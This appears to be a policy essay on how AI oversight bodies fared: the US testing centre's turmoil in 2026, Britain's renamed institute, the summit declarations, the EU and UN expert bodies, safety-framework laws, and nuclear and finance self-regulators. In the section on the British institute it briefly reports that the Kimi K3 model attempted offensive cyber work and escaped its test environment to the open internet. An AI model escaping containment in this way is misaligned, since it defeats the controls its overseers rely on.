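In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct the centre and removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, took over and resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, then also became the centre's acting director. By November the centre still had no permanent director.

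The money has hardly changed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because the centre is also spending a $10 million government loan over two years, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. The two ratios agree well:

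8 × $10 million = $80 million

6 × $15 million = $90 million

Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. The American centre's budget is small for the country that makes most of the leading models, but it was small from the start. The budget therefore shows that the centre has always been weak, and is not evidence that its mission has changed.

### Which reports stopped

In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's new order on AI testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Five months later, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

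That is too sweeping. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, and a joint British-American test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July. An item on a third, GLM-5.3, followed its release in August. In October the centre issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that two security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), worked on them with NIST. The centre's latest draft guidance covers how to measure the extra help a model gives its users. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it for comment on 24 November.

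American models are missing from these recent assessments. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published what they found. The Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the centre can examine them without asking their makers. The centre now publishes more about these models than about those of the American companies it was set up to work with.

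Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In its AI plan, the administration told the centre to study how far Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, publish the results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the latest evaluations had reportedly left out this analysis.

Members of both parties have objected to the secrecy. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, arguing that published tests help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". On 4 August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*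 (2026). Khanna's letter nine days later asked why the administration had removed two directors, blocked reports and taken information about testing agreements offline. (Fall had resigned, according to the Commerce Department, though Khanna cited reports that the White House forced him out.)

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed only in May to let the centre test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but didn't release it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Despite an agreement in September, the government later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according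 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report that explains how to get a model to attack a power grid would help attackers, and companies may share less if they expect the information to become public. But neither reason explains why the government would hide the framework's general rules or the existence of an agreement it had already announced.

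### Has the centre lost independence or gained prominence?

In April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the centre. By October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. In November, ABC News, citing two former officials, described the arrangement as informal.

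Critics who see a loss of independence told ABC News that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could set policy in the public's interest. The order to pause reports and Burns's removal make this worry more credible. An informal reporting line also leaves few documents for Congress to request.

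Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Johnson, writing for CyberScoop, notes that by the time Fall resigned, the White House had made the centre's work a key way of deciding which models have dangerous new abilities. Their best evidence is that the centre appears to have tested two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, days before they went offline earlier in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. But Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest between senior officials and business leaders. A White House official also told The Information that the centre's leaders were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

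The centre was never legally independent, because the commerce secretary could always direct it. It did have some distance from the president's staff and a habit of publishing, but it has now lost much of both. It should have gained influence in return, but there is little sign of that yet. The June order assigned the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The Super Intelligence Force includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In October it gave incident reporting to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as Hashim and Irwin reported, and the report on AI risks went to Trump's council of science advisers. The centre might have expected to do either job.

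If the White House values the centre's judgement, it should soon appoint a permanent director, ask Congress for more money and act on test results that its allies dislike. If it mainly wants control, the post may stay empty and reports on American models may stay private. The evidence up to early December fits the second prediction better, though a few months is a short time for a budget to change.

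The centre still works on its founding problem, so by the test for drift it has not drifted far. Transformer's sources said that it continues to test advanced models, and Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI risk, is still its head of AI safety. Who learns the results has changed more than what the centre studies.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023. Its founding aim was to keep rapid advances in AI from surprising the country. It planned to test models for dangerous capabilities, effects on society, weak safeguards and the possibility of people losing control of them.

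On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office.

Most of the earlier work continued. Five months after the change, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. It also kept some of its work on AI's effects on society, including studies of how chatbots persuade people.

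The loss of the work on bias matters more because, a few weeks earlier, the same department had broken up what remained of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had worked on fairness in algorithms. Nobody now had an obvious duty to study bias in the most advanced commercial models. Each decision looks like a sensible narrowing on its own, so applying the test to one body at a time would miss this gap.

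The institute's record in 2026 suggests that it is good at its remaining job. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from the American centre. The American centre may have found some that the companies didn't mention, so the comparison is only a rough measure of skill. But the vulnerabilities listed do show that the British institute has access to leading foreign models and can find problems in them.

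The joint test of Kimi K3 in July shows both the institute's abilities and their limits. The testers found, in a passage Khanna quotes, that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". In August, during another organisation's tests, the same model escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. The July warning was useful to anyone thinking of running the model, but neither government could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

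The British institute has more than three times the American centre's staff, so money explains part of the difference between them. The British institute also has close ties to the rest of government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Its close connection to the prime minister has not stopped it from testing models or having its results published. This weakens the argument that moving closer to the White House must ruin the American centre, and shifts more of the blame to the pause in reports and the turnover of directors.

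By this test, Britain's institute has adapted. It would fail the test if it stopped studying loss of control, which was part of its founding purpose and is less obviously useful to the police or intelligence agencies than its other work.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to address how governments should respond together to the risks of the most capable AI models. This narrow subject broadened across the declarations from four summits.

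| Summit | Who signed | What the main text put first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Risks from the most capable models, including "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement | Safety, innovation and inclusion, treated as equal goals |
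| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India but not the US or Britain | Wider access to AI, sustainability and effects on work |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The US and more than 80 other countries | AI's benefits, with voluntary safety measures |

The Seoul summit gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety, the summits' original focus, but it still produced a new safety commitment. Sixteen companies promised to publish policies on when a model would be too dangerous to release.

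The break came in Paris, where the French hosts replaced "safety" with "action" in the title. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the US declined to sign the statement. Britain, which had started the series, also declined, objecting that the series had moved away from its original subject. It complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

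A year later the US did sign the New Delhi declaration, which shifted the focus towards faster innovation. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) also presents it as a shift towards voluntary safety measures, but these had always been voluntary, since none of the four declarations was binding.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the text became less specific about extreme risks. The two trends are probably linked, because 80 governments can more easily agree that AI should benefit everyone than agree on what to do about a dangerous model. Many of the new signatories also have no company that builds such models, and had good reason to care more about access and jobs. They could fairly say that the first summit focused on a problem for rich countries and that the later ones corrected that focus.

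Supporters of the change can also argue that leaders no longer needed to discuss extreme risks because technical institutes had taken over. They are partly right. The Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by independent experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its second edition appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit. But scientists can't decide how governments will jointly respond to the dangers they describe. Governments had mainly used the summits to decide that, although a UN dialogue may now take on some of this role.

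The summits are the clearest of the three cases of mission drift. The problem they were created to address has gone from the whole agenda to a small part of it, and that change has lasted through two meetings under different hosts.

### The network of institutes

The summits also produced a network of government institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were the EU and nine countries, including the US, Britain and Japan. They chose to work on methods for assessing risk, the testing of general-purpose models and the risks of AI-generated content.

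By the spring of 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name drops "safety" and "institutes", which suited members that had already dropped "safety" from their own names. It describes the testing work well, and the network has since published a list of good practices and open questions in measuring AI. A shared testing method needs less political agreement than a declaration, so the network is likely to be more stable than the summits. The new name fits work on AI-generated content less well, and if that work ended permanently, it would suggest that the mission had drifted.

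### Why missions change

A new government explains the American change of 2025. No law set out the institute's tasks, so Lutnick could rewrite them in an announcement. In Britain, foreign policy seems at least as likely a reason as the change of party. The Labour government had been in office for seven months when it renamed Britain's institute, three days after the Paris summit, and the new emphasis on security brought Britain closer to the new American administration.

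A host government's attention can change a body as much as its neglect can. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost its board after ministers lost interest. The American centre's trouble in 2026 grew as the White House became more interested, after powerful models had made AI testing a matter of national security. The same president was in charge throughout, so a change of president doesn't explain what happened.

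The summits have no permanent organisation, so each host chooses the title and drafts the declaration. The first host wanted to talk about catastrophic risk, and later hosts had other priorities. Changing hosts affected the summits much as changing ministers affected the British advisory boards.

Dependence on companies' consent has a slower effect. Neither institute can demand access to a model, so each must offer something in return, such as free expert testing or a good relationship with the government. A body in this position has a reason to choose tests that companies find useful and to let companies decide what to publish. Security testing suits everyone fairly well, because no company wants its model to help somebody build a weapon. Findings about bias or misleading marketing would be less welcome. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which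 may mean that the company finds the testing valuable or that the centre is not much of a threat.

This explanation has limits, because the British institute depends on consent as much as the American centre does, yet companies have published its unwelcome findings. The White House, not a company, also reportedly ordered the pause in the centre's reports. Companies' consent probably affects which subjects an institute studies more than what it finds.

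The need to stay useful to the host has a similar effect. A small unit whose work isn't required by law has to show every year that the government needs it. The American centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, evaluate models before purchase. It also tests Chinese models at a time when both parties care about competition with China. A NIST-backed research consortium now focuses on AI "innovation and adoption", according to NIST's list of updates. Each of these tasks is reasonable, and the first two use the same skills as safety testing. But a centre with $10 million a year has to take staff from other work to do them.

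Congress has considered protecting the centre from this pressure. In late June 2026 the House science committee took up a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's tasks into law and raise its budget to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but House rules blocked amendments to raise the budget further. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. The committee's bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to help American companies grow.

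## When is the end of a body a success?

Some members of Congress want to write the American centre's tasks into law so that it lasts. That makes sense for a centre that tests AI models, because companies keep releasing new ones. But some bodies have a job they can finish, such as writing guidelines. A committee that keeps meeting for ten years after it has written them still costs money, takes up its members' time and may give legislators an excuse to wait.

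The end of such a body is a success if three things have happened:

1. The body finished its task.
2. An institution with more authority, such as a legislature or an international organisation, adopted its results.
3. The body handed over its knowledge to the people who continued the work, including its reasons for rejecting some ideas.

The third condition matters because officials can copy a list of principles without knowing why the body chose them. They may then spend months on questions the body had already settled.

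Google's external council met none of these conditions. Britain's AI Security Institute could close successfully only if another organisation took over its testing.

### The EU's expert group

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group had finished its task when its mandate, which had been extended once, ended in July 2020. According to the Commission, it had produced ethics guidelines, 33 policy recommendations, a self-assessment checklist and advice for three sectors. The Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that more than 350 companies and other interested parties had tried out the checklist.

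The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Most reappear in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, as duties for companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring people or detecting exam fraud.

| The group's requirement | Closest duty in the AI Act for high-risk systems |
| --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
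| Technical robustness and safety | Make it accurate, robust and secure against attack |
| Privacy and data governance | Control the quality of the data (other EU law covers most of privacy) |
| Transparency | Keep technical records and give users instructions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Check the data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary |
| Accountability | Run a risk-management system and register the product |

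The act's preamble names the group and its seven principles, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* shows. This matters because similar lists of principles were common by 2019, so the resemblance alone wouldn't prove that the group influenced the law. In its impact assessment, the European Commission also traced the preparation of the law to the group. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) calls the guidelines the backbone of the act's approach to trustworthiness.

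The duties in the table don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. By December 2027, more than seven years will have passed since the group ended.

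### What industry removed and legislators put back

Several members complained that companies had too much influence on the expert group. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, universities 19 and civil society 10, according to slides by Metzinger (2019). In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives, including those from lobby groups, and only four experts in ethics.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an employee of the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting the "red lines" that the final guidelines left out. They proposed several, including ones against research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl,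 the head of the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Legislators later restored part of what the group had deleted. The AI Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It does not cover military systems. In 2026 legislators added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

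Industry wasn't behind every deletion. The draft also had a section on long-term risks, including systems that might escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote saying that many members found such risks unrealistic. Loss of control is now one of the risks that companies must assess if they sign the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models.

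So industry did weaken the guidelines, but this mattered less than it might have because the Commission went on to propose a law. Campaigners who had lost the argument inside the group could then make it again to the European Parliament. They would have had no second chance if the Commission had relied on the guidelines alone.

The handover went less well. In February 2020, five months before the expert group finished, the Commission published a White Paper that first outlined possible AI rules. Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that officials had written the paper without direct input from the group, and that members learned of it from the press. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

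The Commission, by contrast, lists the White Paper among the documents that drew on the group's recommendations. Both accounts can be true, because officials could have used the group's published work without talking to its members. If so, they missed what the published work left out, including the reasons behind the deleted red lines. Members also disagreed about what the group had recommended. In July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) announced that the group had found European citizens "well protected from potential harm or discrimination".

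The recommendations also had gaps that a better handover wouldn't have filled. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Veale (2020) objected that they overlooked who holds power in the digital economy and who controls its infrastructure.

### The UN's advisory body

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI with 39 members. In September 2024 it delivered its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which made seven proposals, including an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments.

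UN member states committed to both of these within days, in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly then created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel is close to what France and Canada had wanted before their plan became the Global Partnership on AI.

| | What the advisory body proposed | What exists in 2026 |
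| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | An independent panel that reports every year | A panel of 40 with a three-year mandate |
| Policy | A dialogue twice a year | One session held, one more planned for May 2027 |

The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). The members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

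The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Brookings summarises several of its findings:

- The US has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.
- The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling agents lag behind.
- Chatbots that flatter their users have links to severe mental health harms.

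"We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News (2026). But the UN panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the evidence. They described the report as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The co-chairs voluntarily gave up the right to recommend policy, whereas the experts at the Global Partnership had fought for it and mostly lost. Governments may find the panel easier to tolerate as a result, but also easier to ignore.

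The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part on equal terms, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. More than 1,500 written submissions had arrived beforehand. Governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The US sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth.

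At a Brookings meeting two weeks later, some participants called the Geneva dialogue the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. The dialogue had no binding rules to adopt, so it is too early to judge it by its effect on companies.

The advisory body easily meets the first condition. It also meets the second, though the General Assembly's authority differs from the European Parliament's. The Assembly can give a panel legitimacy and a budget, but it can't make an AI company do anything. Some of the body's other ideas progressed more slowly. It had proposed a global fund to help poorer countries, but when the panel's report came out in July 2026, Guterres was still promising to set out proposals for building countries' capacity (United Nations, 2026).

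The third condition is harder to judge. The advisory body left a detailed public report, but the panel published its first findings 22 months later, a long gap in such a fast-changing field. The successors could also be short-lived. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the dialogue is authorized to meet only once more. If governments let both expire, the advisory body will have led only to two more temporary bodies.

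### From the Seoul promise to law

A voluntary practice can also outlast the event or body that promoted it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and others joined later. Each company would state in its framework how much risk was too much and how it would respond.

The EU drew on this practice in its July 2025 code of practice. Signing the code is optional, but the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models are binding. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign but still has to follow the act. California then made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers through SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

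| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs a framework | Companies that signed | Companies that sign | Developers of the most powerful models with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Who can read it | The public, apart from sensitive details | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public gets a summary | The public, apart from sensitive details |
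| Who sets the risk limits | The company, with advice from its government and others | The company | The company |
| If the risk is too high | Don't develop or release the model | Don't go ahead | Do what the framework says |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

Both governments added to the promise. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories of the EU code must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing the model. California law requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns.

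But the promise also lost some of its force. In Seoul, the companies had agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, so the company has to stop only if its framework says it will. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

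Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. SB 53 lets a developer make a major change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could lawfully have dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. The Seoul text had also allowed companies to make such changes if they explained them. SB 53 made the explanation compulsory but left the original promise voluntary.

In Europe, the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that formal approval wasn't necessary because codes have "limited legal effect". Companies can still rely on the code if the authorities judge it adequate. The EU's enforcement powers for these models began only in August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

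Even so, a company that breaks its framework in 2026 could be fined, which was not the case in 2024. The laws also encourage companies to address the same topics in their frameworks. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, outlined what a safety framework should contain and marked the parts that came from the EU code or the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the code's safety chapter to influence norms outside Europe.

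### The case that voluntary bodies delay law

Opponents of voluntary governance say these cases are exceptions and that a voluntary scheme usually makes a law seem unnecessary. Metzinger's charge of ethics washing rested partly on this view, and Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with his criticism of the expert group.

Economists call this pre-emption. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled it in three steps. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it does, both sides lobby and legislators settle the rules. Companies can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that it isn't worth the time and money.

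Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign that was certain to succeed would cost $30 million. The public won't campaign if:

value of the law − value of the voluntary measures ≤ cost of the campaign

Voluntary measures worth $70 million are therefore enough to prevent the law. If a campaign cost $60 million, perhaps because the people harmed were scattered and the subject was technical, companies would need to offer measures worth only $40 million.

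In this simple example, the public gets $70 million whether or not it accepts the companies' offer, because a successful campaign would bring $100 million and cost $30 million. The companies gain if their own measures are cheaper than complying with the law. Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which pre-emption leaves both sides better off, so the model supports the critics' prediction but not necessarily their complaint.

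The complaint is stronger when the public can't see what it is getting. If people believe a scheme is worth $70 million when it is worth $20 million, they give up a law that would have left them $50 million better off. They also lose if companies abandon the measures once the campaigners stop campaigning. Both problems are serious in AI, where much of the safety work happens in private and a company can amend its own promises.

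Maxwell and colleagues tested one part of the model with American data on toxic emissions. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that emissions fell more in states where more people belonged to such groups. This suggests that companies restrain themselves when they fear regulation, but it isn't evidence that their restraint prevents regulation.

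*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The 2017 working paper had reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part.

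These experiments measured what people wanted, not whether a legislature passed a law, and people may worry more about AI than about a familiar kind of pollution. Still, the finding about participation suggests that the White House accord of September 2026, which Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, may do less to discourage legislation than an accord with every large developer would.

Delay can also accompany a real benefit. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models companies, activists and a regulator over time and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A regulator may sensibly wait to see whether companies solve a problem themselves, but the public bears the harm in the meantime.

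The EU expert group provides some direct evidence of delay. It was supposed to recommend laws as well as write guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta, it stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late. It did not resume before the guidelines came out in April 2019. But the Commission still proposed the AI Act about two years later. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had taken office in 2019 promising to regulate AI, so the group probably deserves more credit for what the law contains than for the fact that the law exists.

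The American record fits the critics' argument better. The White House has relied on voluntary commitments since 2023, and Congress still hasn't passed a general law on the safety of advanced models. The June 2026 order on model testing expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But many Republicans opposed regulation, and Congress passes few laws on any difficult subject, so it might not have passed one even without the commitments.

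### How to tell a stepping stone from a delay

Counting how often laws follow voluntary schemes wouldn't show whether the schemes speed up or delay those laws. Companies are most likely to set up a scheme when they expect a law, so many schemes would come just before laws even if every scheme delayed the law. A better test would compare two places where legislators were equally close to acting and only one had a voluntary scheme, but such pairs are rare.

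It is easier to observe what happens while a scheme is running. The scheme is more likely to lead to legislation if officials keep drafting rules during that time and its promises are specific enough to copy into a law. The Seoul commitments were specific enough because they promised a published framework with thresholds, which a legislature can require. A promise to act responsibly is much harder to turn into law. An end date also helps, because legislators then have to decide what comes next.

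The companies' lobbying may be the best evidence of whether they are using voluntary promises to delay regulation. A company that keeps a promise already pays most of the cost of complying with a law that requires the same thing, and it gains if the law makes careless rivals pay too. Anthropic, which already had a safety framework, supported SB 53. A company that promises something and then opposes any law requiring it is probably stalling, unless it objects to some other part of the bill.

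The White House accord will allow a clear test of this kind if Congress takes up its suggestion to turn the four layers of control into law. The six signatories have already agreed to use outside auditors. A bill requiring large developers to do so, and to publish the findings, would show which signatories were willing to be held to their promise.

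## Which oversight bodies have lasted, and why?

An oversight body can last because it does its job well or because it never gives anyone a reason to close it, and its age doesn't show which. A more useful test is whether it ever made anyone do something expensive they wanted to avoid, and what happened to the body afterwards.

American nuclear utilities, stockbrokers and biologists have each had an oversight body that lasted for decades. Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are much younger, but their founders gave them more protection than most company boards have.

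### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, says that INPO has no legal authority over its members and works through peer pressure. At the time, INPO sent a team to each plant about once every 17 months and applied standards above the legal minimum.

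Some of the inspectors are on loan from other utilities, so they know from experience where a plant's staff might cut corners. The industry helps write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO grades each plant, briefs the utility's chief executive, and shows every plant's results to all the chief executives at a yearly conference. A warning about poor maintenance can get lost on its way up through a large company, but a chief executive whose peers have just seen a plant's bad grade has a strong reason to act.

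Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island, finds that self-regulation was surprisingly successful. The utilities were hostages because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country, so each company had a stake in how the others ran their plants. Most also sold electricity in separate territories, so helping another utility seldom meant helping a competitor.

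Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the federal regulator, puts more weight on liability law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, far less than it could lose from a long shutdown, so fear of the public and the government better explains INPO's founding. Congress raised the limit sharply in 1988, so the liability rule may have helped to keep INPO going.

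Insurance also makes a bad inspection expensive. INPO's reports go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly set up. It covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity when a reactor is out of service. In theory a utility can leave INPO, but Devanney argues that its plant would then be nearly impossible to insure.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut down a nuclear plant. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent a damning letter to the company that ran it, and the company's two top executives left within months. INPO's opinion mattered much more once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

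### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent in the late 2000s, according to *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010). With that improvement, a plant produces about 50 per cent more electricity. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, an INPO executive says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Much of INPO's advice therefore paid for itself, which made it easier to follow.

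INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because from the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition and specialist operators bought badly run plants. Running time is also a better measure of reliability than of safety. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but in 2002, after two decades of INPO inspections, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

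The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", which is good evidence that INPO isn't lenient. But outsiders can't check its findings, because its reports are secret. INPO's officials told GAO that publishing them would make plant staff less candid. They are probably right, but the secrecy also keeps some safety warnings from the public. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private.

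The NRC also cut its special inspections of plant management from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of its own inspections. But Nieh has recently justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the government cuts inspections too far, INPO's success will weaken the regulator that helped make it effective.

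INPO is also having trouble with newcomers. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new types of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. Most companies exploring new reactors have never built one, so they haven't yet seen INPO's help raise their income. An accident at one of their reactors could still hurt the older utilities, which can't make them join.

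### FINRA

Brokerage firms have less choice about joining an oversight body. In 1938, Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers was founded in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

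FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion can put the firm out of business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. FINRA therefore has a regulator's backing and control of something its members can't do without, both of which INPO gets from others.

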